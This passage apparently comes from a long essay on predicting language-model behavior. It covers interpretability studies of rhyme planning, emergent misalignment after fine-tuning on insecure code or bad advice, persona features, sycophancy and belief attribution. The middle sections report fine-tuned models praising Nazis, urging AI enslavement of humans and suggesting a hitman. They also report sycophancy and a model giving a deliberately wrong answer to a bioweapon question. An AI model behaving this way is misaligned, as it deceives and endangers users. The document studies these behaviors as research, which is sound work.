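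This shows that the model prepares for the rhyme but not how early it starts, because a model that found its rhyme just before writing "bathed" would produce the same result. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, setting only these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of token only toward the end of the second line.

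The open models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models toward "light" or "night", they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. So saying that a model "has already chosen the word" may be an overstatement, even for the two models that respond at the line break.

### Looking up the rhyme near the end

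In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition. They say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word or concept and also the earlier words that prepare for it. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 985 first lines of couplets.

The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuit mostly resembled improvisation. The model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention copied the rhyme sound represented there into the second line, where it raised the scores of rhyming words.

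Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those of another couplet. The largest models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning on Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The words in the middle of the line also changed. To check whether these words led up to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen deleted the last word of the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the rewritten lines were no better suited to it.

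These results may be compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, although they found preparation in every model, including Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could look up the rhyme whichever words came before it. Their test could therefore miss weak preparation that shows up once the first line is hidden. The results are also compatible if Qwen3 prepares only the last few words. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features in the 14B model that promoted a specific rhyme word shortly before it was due. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

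### A rhyme that is present but unused

A probe can find information that a model never uses, as in the Othello example. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that this happens with rhymes. Ma and Rui used 1,000 couplets to train probes that predict a model's upcoming rhyme word from its hidden state at the line break, and compared them with probes trained at the first token of the second line. The line-break probes should be more accurate if the line break holds special information about the rhyme. In the Gemma 3 family, their advantage grew with model size, from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also showed a clear advantage.

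The probe results alone would suggest that all the largest models plan at the line break. To test whether the models use the information the probes detected, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding hidden state from another. They paired prompts that differed in one word, such as "fright" and "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word. The table gives the share of lines that did when they replaced the hidden states at every layer, at either the last word or the line break. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

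| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Ma and Rui replaced the model's hidden state one layer at a time. In the early layers, replacing it at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stopped working and replacing it at the line break began to work. They traced most of this shift to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they transferred the other prompt's rhyme through only these heads, 57% of lines used it, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire hidden state at the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

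Ma and Rui suggest that when a model stores a rhyme at the line break but doesn't use it, the storage may be a side effect of attention. If the line break attends strongly to the last word before it, its hidden state will carry information about that word even when no later component uses it.

The sample was small, with only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at Gemma's best layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. But the contrast with the other models is far too large for the small sample and this variation to explain. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma splits a comma and the following line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them and show no effect at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B.

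### A word injected too early

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Haiku intervention on four small open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters), using publicly available transcoders. When a prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, injecting a different word's feature at the line break did not change the rhyme. The injection worked almost exclusively at the prompt's final token.

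Those prompts left the models nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended prompts at the line break and had the models write the whole line. Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, which should have come at the end if the injected feature acted as a plan. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word and ends on the poem's original rhyme. If we had attributed to the model an intention to end the line on "around", we would have predicted the wrong position for the word.

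However, Jacopin had chosen features that promote a word immediately, and these may differ from the planning features in Haiku. He therefore also tried patching, which doesn't require choosing features. He paired poems that were identical except for the last word before the line break, and replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the one from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test was large enough to detect a shift of about 1.4%. The two hidden states did differ, so the hidden state at the line break contained some information about the preceding word.

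Jacopin fixed the criteria for success before running these tests. He says that he did not recover the planning found in Haiku, but does not claim to have refuted it. His models are much smaller than Haiku, and only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for the patching test. The result fits the findings of Maar and colleagues and of Ma and Rui that most of the larger models they tested did not depend on the line break either.

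### What a planning claim predicts

Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B rhyme with whichever word Ma and Rui put at the end of the first line 90% and 85% of the time, respectively. A reader given couplets from both would have no reason to attribute a plan to only one of them. But replacing the line break redirects most of the 27B model's rhymes and none of the 12B model's. Saying that both models plan the rhyme would predict their poems equally well but could be wrong about how one of them works, a limitation shared by Dennett's bet on the mathematicians.

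The 12B model may still plan somewhere other than the line break, or begin planning partway through the second line. But the claim that it chose the rhyme before starting the line is different from the claim that it rhymes, and implies additional predictions.

One prediction is that the model should still rhyme if it loses access to the last word of the first line after reaching the line break. Maar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B by blocking later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when either was blocked, but did poorly when both were. If Llama 3.1 70B relies only on the last word, blocking that word alone should stop it from rhyming well. If Llama could still rhyme, the unused information at its line break would be a working backup, which Ma and Rui's patching could have missed because it left the last word intact.

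Someone who wants to monitor or control a model also needs to know which claim is true. A probe at the line break could help predict Llama's rhyme, but changing the hidden state there would not change the rhyme, whereas in Gemma 3 27B it usually would.

Planning can also affect ordinary text when an earlier word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To write "an", the model has to take account of a noun it hasn't written yet. The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, features for the coming noun were already active. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed made it more likely.

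Hanna and Ameisen used a similar task to rule out the explanation that the small models didn't know the answer. In this task, some dogs leave and the model has to say how many remain. The small models could work out that one dog was left, but wrote "there are 1 dog". Someone who correctly attributed to them the belief that one dog remained would have expected "there is", because a person who knows the number before starting the sentence normally picks the verb to match.

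## Personas, emergent misalignment and sycophancy

People who build and use language models also want to predict broad traits, such as whether a model will be honest, and how further training will change those traits. A model is misaligned if it acts against its users' interests or its developer's intentions. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

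### Training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent answers.

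The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Betley and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause. The broad misalignment largely went away when they trained on code without the flaws, and also when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for educational purposes. In the second case, the assistant's code was the same as in the original experiment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the replies seem to show.

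They also compared the model with a jailbroken one, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied but didn't become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. Training on insecure code also misaligned a base model, which has had pre-training but no fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on reversing a developer's safety training.

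Belief-desire attribution gives conflicting forecasts for this experiment. Someone who sees the Assistant as a helpful agent with one new bad habit would expect bad code and good advice, but someone who thinks only a malicious programmer would hide flaws in a beginner's code would expect malice elsewhere too. The researchers did find malice elsewhere, so it matters whether anyone expected it beforehand.

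### What researchers expected

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, told Filan (2025) that the team found the effect by accident. In an earlier project, they had tested whether models can describe behavior they have learned. A model trained on insecure code gave itself low scores when they asked it to rate its alignment from 0 to 100. Betley wondered whether the scores were accurate and tried some open-ended questions. The first clue therefore came from asking the model about itself, not from a theory or from examining its activations.

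Before publishing, the team surveyed AI and AI safety researchers, who rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible experimental results. They did this without knowing which results were real, so hindsight could not easily affect their ratings. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Evans calls the survey a "little survey" in a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, so it may have had few respondents. They also rated how surprising the result was, which differs from making a forecast because they did not have to say what they expected instead. But they could reason from the Assistant's character, from what they knew about neural networks, or from both. The survey therefore suggests that neither method, as specialists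 used it in early 2025, led many of them to expect this outcome. Evans says he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted it.

### How much depends on the questions

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Filan points out that the rate was about 6% on a larger set of preregistered questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Critics add that the jailbroken model scored about 5% on the preregistered questions, and that an open Qwen model trained on insecure code reached only about 5% on either set.

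The rate also rises when the questions resemble the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python strings, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model on sequences of numbers, many with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and it gave the most misaligned answers when they phrased the questions like its training prompts.

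Researchers later trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Critics argue that this required less generalization, because many of the test questions are also requests for advice. Defenders reply that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from telling someone to start a pyramid scheme.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful answers in three fields. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight selected questions.

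| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

When they trained the models on good answers from the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%. Both sets of models answered the same questions, so the selection of questions can't explain this difference. But because of that selection, the figures are a poor guide to how often a misaligned model would misbehave in ordinary use.

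A low rate doesn't show that the model is mostly harmless either. Evans notes that the questions are neutral, so even a thoroughly malicious agent could answer many of them without revealing its malice. For example, an agent that wanted to hide its intentions would not name Hitler when asked whom it would invite to a dinner party.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic offer a theory of why narrow training has such broad effects. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. On their theory, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

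Hiding a security flaw in a beginner's code is evidence of malice, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful teacher would write the same code, so training on it gives little evidence of malice. The theory also applies to traits unrelated to good and evil. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which fits a character living in the nineteenth century.

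In its strictest form, the theory treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. If $c$ is a character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the answer in the training data, the probability of each character after one example is

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose there are only three possible characters, with starting probabilities of 99% for a helpful one, 0.9% for one that is malicious about everything, and 0.1% for one that is malicious only about code. Suppose also that each malicious character would hide a flaw in 80% of its replies, and the helpful one in 1%. After three flawed replies, the probabilities are about 0.02%, 90% and 10%. The flawed replies nearly rule out the helpful character, but they fit both malicious characters equally well, so the generally malicious one is still nine times as likely as the one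 malicious only about code.

The prediction of broad misalignment therefore depends on which malicious characters were more probable to begin with. Evans similarly argues that someone who is kind and honest about everything except Python would be very strange and would hardly appear in the pre-training text, while a generally bad character is easier to find there.

Applied literally, the formula predicts far too much misalignment. It implies that the helpful character would vanish after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong for the evidence. Evans describes the trained model as a mixture that sometimes shows the old helpful persona and sometimes a bad one. Someone could have used the theory to predict which way the behavior would change, but not whether the rate of misaligned answers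 would be 6%, 20% or 50%.

The theory also doesn't determine which character an example suggests. Marks and colleagues say that wrong medical answers could come from a malicious character or a sarcastic one. Someone who helps with any harmful request might be a loyal servant or might not care about harm. The jailbroken model in the 2025 experiment showed little broad misalignment, which fits the loyal servant. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some Anthropic models trained to answer every request were somewhat misaligned, which fits indifference to harm. The theory is consistent with either result unless the forecaster chooses the character before training.

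### Inoculation prompting and the order of events

If a training example affects a model through what it suggests about the Assistant, developers can change that effect by changing the prompt. In inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers described in 2025, developers keep the bad answer but add a request for it to the user's message. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way on insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned. They compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

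Evans says that asking for the insecure code removes the misalignment "for the most part". His team calls the exception "conditional misalignment", which suggests that some bad behavior remains under certain conditions.

The persona selection model explains inoculation prompting well, but only after the fact. Betley and colleagues had already found in early 2025 that an explicit request for insecure code prevented broad misalignment, which led them to propose that intent plays a role. Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model a year later, crediting the general idea to several writers from 2022 onward. Anyone who knew the idea could have used it to predict emergent misalignment, but apparently nobody published that prediction.

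Marks and colleagues make some predictions without reporting a test. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) secret could train it to say either that it doesn't know the contents or that it can't reveal them. The claim of ignorance is a lie, so the theory predicts that a model trained to make it will become more willing to lie about other things.

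### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They first showed that insecure code isn't the only training data that causes it. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. This is consistent with the persona selection model, since absurd advice could come from someone who is joking. But the scoring may also have contributed to the difference, because it classed satirical answers as incoherent.

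They then applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o's middle layer. They had trained it on activations from pre-training text because they expected the relevant features to exist before fine-tuning. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after GPT-4o learned the wrong answers. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that looked most promising and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

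One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, had the greatest influence. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This fits their claim that fine-tuning selects a character the network could already simulate.

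The chains of thought that some reasoning models write before answering gave further evidence. OpenAI's o3-mini normally referred to its role as ChatGPT, but after training that rewarded insecure code, it sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona. Other models rewarded for bad advice mentioned "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". Researchers could read these descriptions without interpreting the models' internal features, although a written chain of thought doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

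The toxic persona feature has also helped forecast misalignment. It was more active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and its average activation on a single prompt distinguished those models from the aligned ones. They report that it sometimes showed a training procedure was causing misalignment before their test questions did. This forecasts behavior from a model's activations, but only once training has started.

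### Persona features in open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in the four open models in the table. For each field, they took the 200 features whose activation rose most and read descriptions of the texts that activate them. They prioritized features associated with jailbreaks, manipulation, cruelty or mockery, and features for refusal and empathy that training had weakened. This left about 30 candidates per model.

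Steering with about one in five of the candidate features caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" or uncensored version of itself. Adding it raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful answers. Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered their rates of misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields.

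A feature that can cause misalignment doesn't necessarily cause it in a particular trained model. The features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned versions of those models across the three fields. Predicting which repair would work requires knowing which features training used.

Vetter and colleagues then asked where these features come from. Because the developers don't publish the models' pre-training text, the researchers instead searched a million documents from an open collection for the ones that activated the features most. These documents often contained stories of villains, domination and harmful schemes.

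Training the models on these human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. So learning to predict stories about villains isn't enough to make a model villainous. The persona selection model can explain this, because a story about someone else is weak evidence about the Assistant, whereas an answer to a user shows how the Assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the wording of machine-written text makes the difference. If it's the wording, the persona selection model explains less of the result.

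### Persona vectors and forecasts from training data

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found similar directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (present invented information as fact). According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors causes the matching behavior. System prompts, examples in the context and training data can all move a model along these vectors.

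Such vectors also suggest a way to forecast what a set of training data will do before anyone trains on it. For each prompt $x$, let $y$ be the answer in the data and $\hat{y}$ the answer the model would give now. If $v$ is the persona vector and $h$ the average hidden state while the model reads an answer, the data's push toward the trait is roughly the average over all prompts of

$$\bigl(h(x, y) - h(x, \hat{y})\bigr) \cdot v$$

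A large positive average means the answers in the data show more of the trait than the model's own answers, so training on them should strengthen the trait. This calculation could flag a problem even when no single answer looks bad to a human. It could also fail, because a model may learn to show the trait only when responding to prompts like those in the data.

### A mechanism with a psychological label

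Predicting behavior from a persona feature combines the two methods. The feature is a list of numbers that researchers can find, measure and add to a model's activations without assuming that the model is rational. But they name the feature after reading the texts that activate it, and use that name to decide what behavior to expect. To predict how a model steered with the toxic persona feature will answer a question about marriage, they ask what a toxic person would say.

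Vetter and colleagues compared their candidate features with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of strongly changed features. In the three models where they report averages, the candidates produced misaligned answers between 2.2% and 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features. The size of a feature's change during training, a purely mechanistic measure, didn't predict how strongly it would affect behavior. In this experiment, interpreting the features in terms of character predicted their effects better.

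It was still not a very good guide, since about four in five candidates had no such effect. A broad label can also cover features with different effects. For example, three strong features in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt, including a demand for worship and rigid rules about gender roles.

Finding a persona feature doesn't fully repay what Dennett called the "loan of intelligence", the intelligence that an explanation assumes and must later explain. We can locate where a trait is represented and change its strength, but this doesn't explain how simpler parts produce malicious advice. Chen and colleagues broke their "evil" vector down into more specific features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, but these still describe what people think and do.

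### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. A natural explanation is that the Assistant wants approval. If so, we would expect it to agree more when the user states an opinion first, to back down when the user objects, and to praise a poem more warmly if the user wrote it. We would also expect it to criticize frankly when the user clearly values frank criticism, because that would earn approval.

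The design stance leads to many of the same predictions. Fine-tuning favors answers that people rate highly, and people often like being agreed with, so we should expect the model to agree with users whether or not we describe it as wanting anything.

The desire for approval may not belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that a developer trains to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch between personas until it finds one that the user enjoys. Each persona could be sincere, and none would need to want the user's attention. Someone who attributed a desire for approval to the Assistant would expect it to flatter users consistently, but this model might stubbornly argue with a user who enjoys arguments.

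A sycophancy vector supports different predictions from those based on a desire for approval. A reply should be more sycophantic if the hidden state extends further along the vector, and subtracting the vector should make the model more willing to disagree. Before Chen and colleagues, researchers had found a sycophancy feature in a Claude model that was active on text in which people flatter each other. Adding the feature made the Assistant sycophantic. Attributing a desire for approval to the model doesn't specify which direction in the hidden state to change, or by how much.

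The two accounts could lead to different predictions when a user asks for harsh criticism of an essay. An agent that wants approval would criticize the essay. Adding the vector should therefore make the model's criticism harsher if the vector represents a desire to please, but should make the model praise the essay if it represents flattery. Steering the model on this request would help show what the vector represents, whereas a test using only users who enjoy praise could not.

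The persona selection model also predicts that how far a trained behavior spreads depends on the kind of character the training answers suggest. Suppose a developer trains a model to praise weak essays. If nothing in the prompts calls for praise, the answers suggest a flatterer, and the model should also become more likely to agree with false claims about medicine. If the prompts explain that the writers are young children who need encouragement, the answers suggest a kind teacher, and the flattery should spread less to other topics.

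### When the Assistant doesn't behave like a person

Marks and colleagues discuss several cases that seem to count against their theory. For example, some models that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Few people with that ability would make this mistake, so it seems strange for a human-like character to make it.

They reply by comparing the network to an author. A character in a story might claim that water boils at 50°C because the author wants the character to be wrong or doesn't know the right answer. The line is still an attempt to portray the character unless it serves some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers. They argue that the network is likewise trying to simulate a competent Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well.

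The reply is reasonable, but if a human-like answer confirms the theory and a strange answer only shows that the network portrayed the character badly, no answer can count against the theory. To avoid this, we need evidence about the network's abilities that doesn't come from the failure itself. For example, researchers could have the same network complete a comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 in a textbook or in a conversation between two teachers. If it made the same mistake everywhere, that would support the limited-ability explanation. If only the Assistant got it wrong, the network would have the ability, and defenders of the theory would have to explain why the Assistant doesn't know the answer.

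In another of their examples, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed in its reasoning that this was correct, but answered that it was incorrect, before correcting itself and apologizing. Lack of knowledge can't explain the error, which Marks and colleagues attribute to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the network represents the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as a character who suspects a trick question and says no, and as a character who knows arithmetic.

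The bias alone would explain the first wrong answer. The idea of conflicting characters adds to that explanation only if it predicts when the bias will weaken. If the network treats the question as a trick, telling it that a young child is checking homework should make "No" less common. If "No" stays just as common whatever situation the prompt implies, a simple learned habit would be the better explanation.

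Marks and colleagues also say that when a model fails to repeat a word many times, the Assistant persona has broken down and the network has gone back to producing plausible text. This account describes the result but, unlike the explanation based on attention sinks, doesn't suggest how to prevent the failure.

Conversely, the Assistant's preferences also appear in text where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant would get a probability problem, and on tails, it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the network gave the two results about equal probability across many versions of the test.

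Someone who thought fine-tuning affects only the Assistant's own lines would not have predicted this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. They accept that such observations don't yet show which explanation is right.

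Even their prediction about lying may have an exception. They imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray Alice as a liar, which should make the Assistant less honest elsewhere. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the denial would be true.

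If the training didn't make the model more dishonest, a defender of the theory could claim that the network had switched characters. Researchers could check this by looking at the activations while the model denies knowing about the Olympics. Marks and colleagues expect a network to represent the Assistant's lies much as it represents lies by people in its pre-training text. Features for deception should therefore be active if Alice is lying and inactive if the network has switched to Bob.

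## Ordinary requests and new prompts

Most requests to a chatbot involve no glitch tokens, endless repetition or unusual training. Suppose a user types, "Write a short message in Portuguese telling my friend Inês that I can't come to her cabin this weekend. Don't mention money." Probably nobody has ever sent exactly this request. Anyone can still predict most of what matters about the reply within seconds by assuming that the Assistant understands the request and aims to satisfy it. The message will be in Portuguese, address Inês, decline politely, and give either no reason or one unrelated to money.

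We can use the same assumption to predict follow-ups. If the user asks for a warmer version, the new message should still decline and leave out money. But we can't use the assumption to predict which excuse the Assistant will invent, or whether the message will open with "Oi" or "Olá". We might also fail to predict details such as an English translation that the user didn't ask for.

### What a circuit-level forecast would take

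To make the same forecast from the model's internals, a researcher would have to find what represents the language, the refusal and the ban on money, and work out how these affect perhaps forty tokens in a row. The ban is awkward to deal with because the word "money" is in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found concept induction heads, which help a model translate words from its context. On their own, these heads might make "dinheiro", the Portuguese word for money, more likely. The researcher would have to show that the representation of the ban outweighs this effect throughout the message.

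Existing tools don't provide this in advance. An attribution graph, like the one Lindsey and colleagues drew for the rhyming couplet, describes one prompt that the model has already processed, so researchers who have the graph can also have the reply. They then have to interpret the features and test their interpretation by altering the model. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

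Mechanistic forecasts can take little work once the mechanism is known, because one mechanism can support many forecasts. After Land and Bartolo worked out how to recognize under-trained tokens, they could rank a whole vocabulary with one calculation, and the induction rule applies to any repeated sequence. But none of the mechanisms in the earlier cases explains how a model carries out requests in general, so a forecaster would have to start almost from scratch with the message to Inês.

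The everyday forecast takes little effort partly because the forecaster already knows so much. A person who has declined invitations knows what such messages contain and why someone might want to avoid mentioning money in them. Someone without this knowledge would find the reply much harder to predict, even if they attributed the right desires to the Assistant.

### A new name for Robespierre

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a model can also explain its behavior more simply than the alternatives. They mainly oppose a view they call bibliotechnism, which they develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires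 of its own.

If bibliotechnism is right, a model's words have meaning only because they inherit it from people, as the words on a photocopy do. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a program that replaces the names in human sentences with other names. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but has meaning because its words and structure come from people. They think a modern model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, since training on intelligible text leads the model to produce intelligible text.

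New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him in the training data. In a second task, a model would draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and use the names to describe it, so the things it named would not have existed until it drew them.

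If we assume that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can explain its description and predict its answers to new questions. If asked where Starlight was born, the model should have Arras in mind, though it may answer vaguely if it also wants to keep Starlight's identity secret. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with explaining why someone bought a cup of coffee. An explanation based on the person's cells would be far more complicated than one based on a desire for coffee, and not accurate enough to justify the added complexity. By contrast, saying that an apple wants to fall is no simpler than appealing to gravity and predicts less.

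They explain what an attributed intention would predict, but not how often the prediction is right. They give one transcript for the first task and none for the second, though they expect models to manage it. They also accept that success would support a weaker conclusion, that the model has internal states that represent things in the world. A model that represented Starlight as Robespierre might answer every follow-up question correctly without intending anything by the name.

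### Trained to follow instructions

We can also predict the message to Inês from the design stance. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and the user has given one, so the model will probably follow it. This prediction takes no longer than the one from beliefs and desires, gives the same result, and attributes no mental states to the model.

The forecaster still has to think about the user's mental states. For example, whether "I can't get a cheap train" counts as mentioning money depends on what the user wants to hide from Inês. Once the forecaster knows what the instruction means, they can predict that the model will follow it without asking whether the model wants anything.

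Lederman and Mahowald reject the ideas that training on human feedback, or the intentions of a model's creators, could explain how new names come to refer to things. They expect that a model without feedback training could also handle the task. They also find it odd to suppose that the same model would write meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot, but not if another team built it to measure how probable sentences are. These objections concern where the meaning comes from, and only slightly weaken the design stance as a way of predicting behavior. Someone who knows that a model has only been trained to continue text can still predict that it will continue a sensible task sensibly.

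The design-stance prediction needs more detail when the model lacks information. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to book a table at a restaurant that closed yesterday. We can't predict whether it will try just from knowing that it follows instructions. If we consider what the model knows, we expect it to try unless it has seen news of the closure. A defender of the design stance can add that the model acts only on information from its training and context. That addition serves the same purpose in the prediction as attributing a belief, so the two predictions become hard to tell apart.

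The two approaches can give different answers about why a model did something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, adds that the correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and demands only a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to deceive the user. But it frequently added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a deceiver would hide.

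Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind think Gemma was probably combining its trained tendency to refuse with the instruction to give a letter. They also allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user but could not suppress its usual disclaimer. The example counts against only one attributed motive, because an agent that wanted both to refuse and to obey might also give a wrong letter and admit it.

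### One belief behind sixteen answers

A belief that is useful for prediction should connect a model's answers to different questions. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease should estimate a high probability of it, recommend a test and accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way, using nine models that ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

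The study used three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

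For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs. One was a probability between 0 and 1, and two were multiple-choice judgments of how likely the event was. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was requested without further guidance, and the other 12 were responses to four decision problems, each stated in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test, or to consider a bet that wins four points or loses one. Anyone who maximizes the expected payoff should make the same choice in all three versions.

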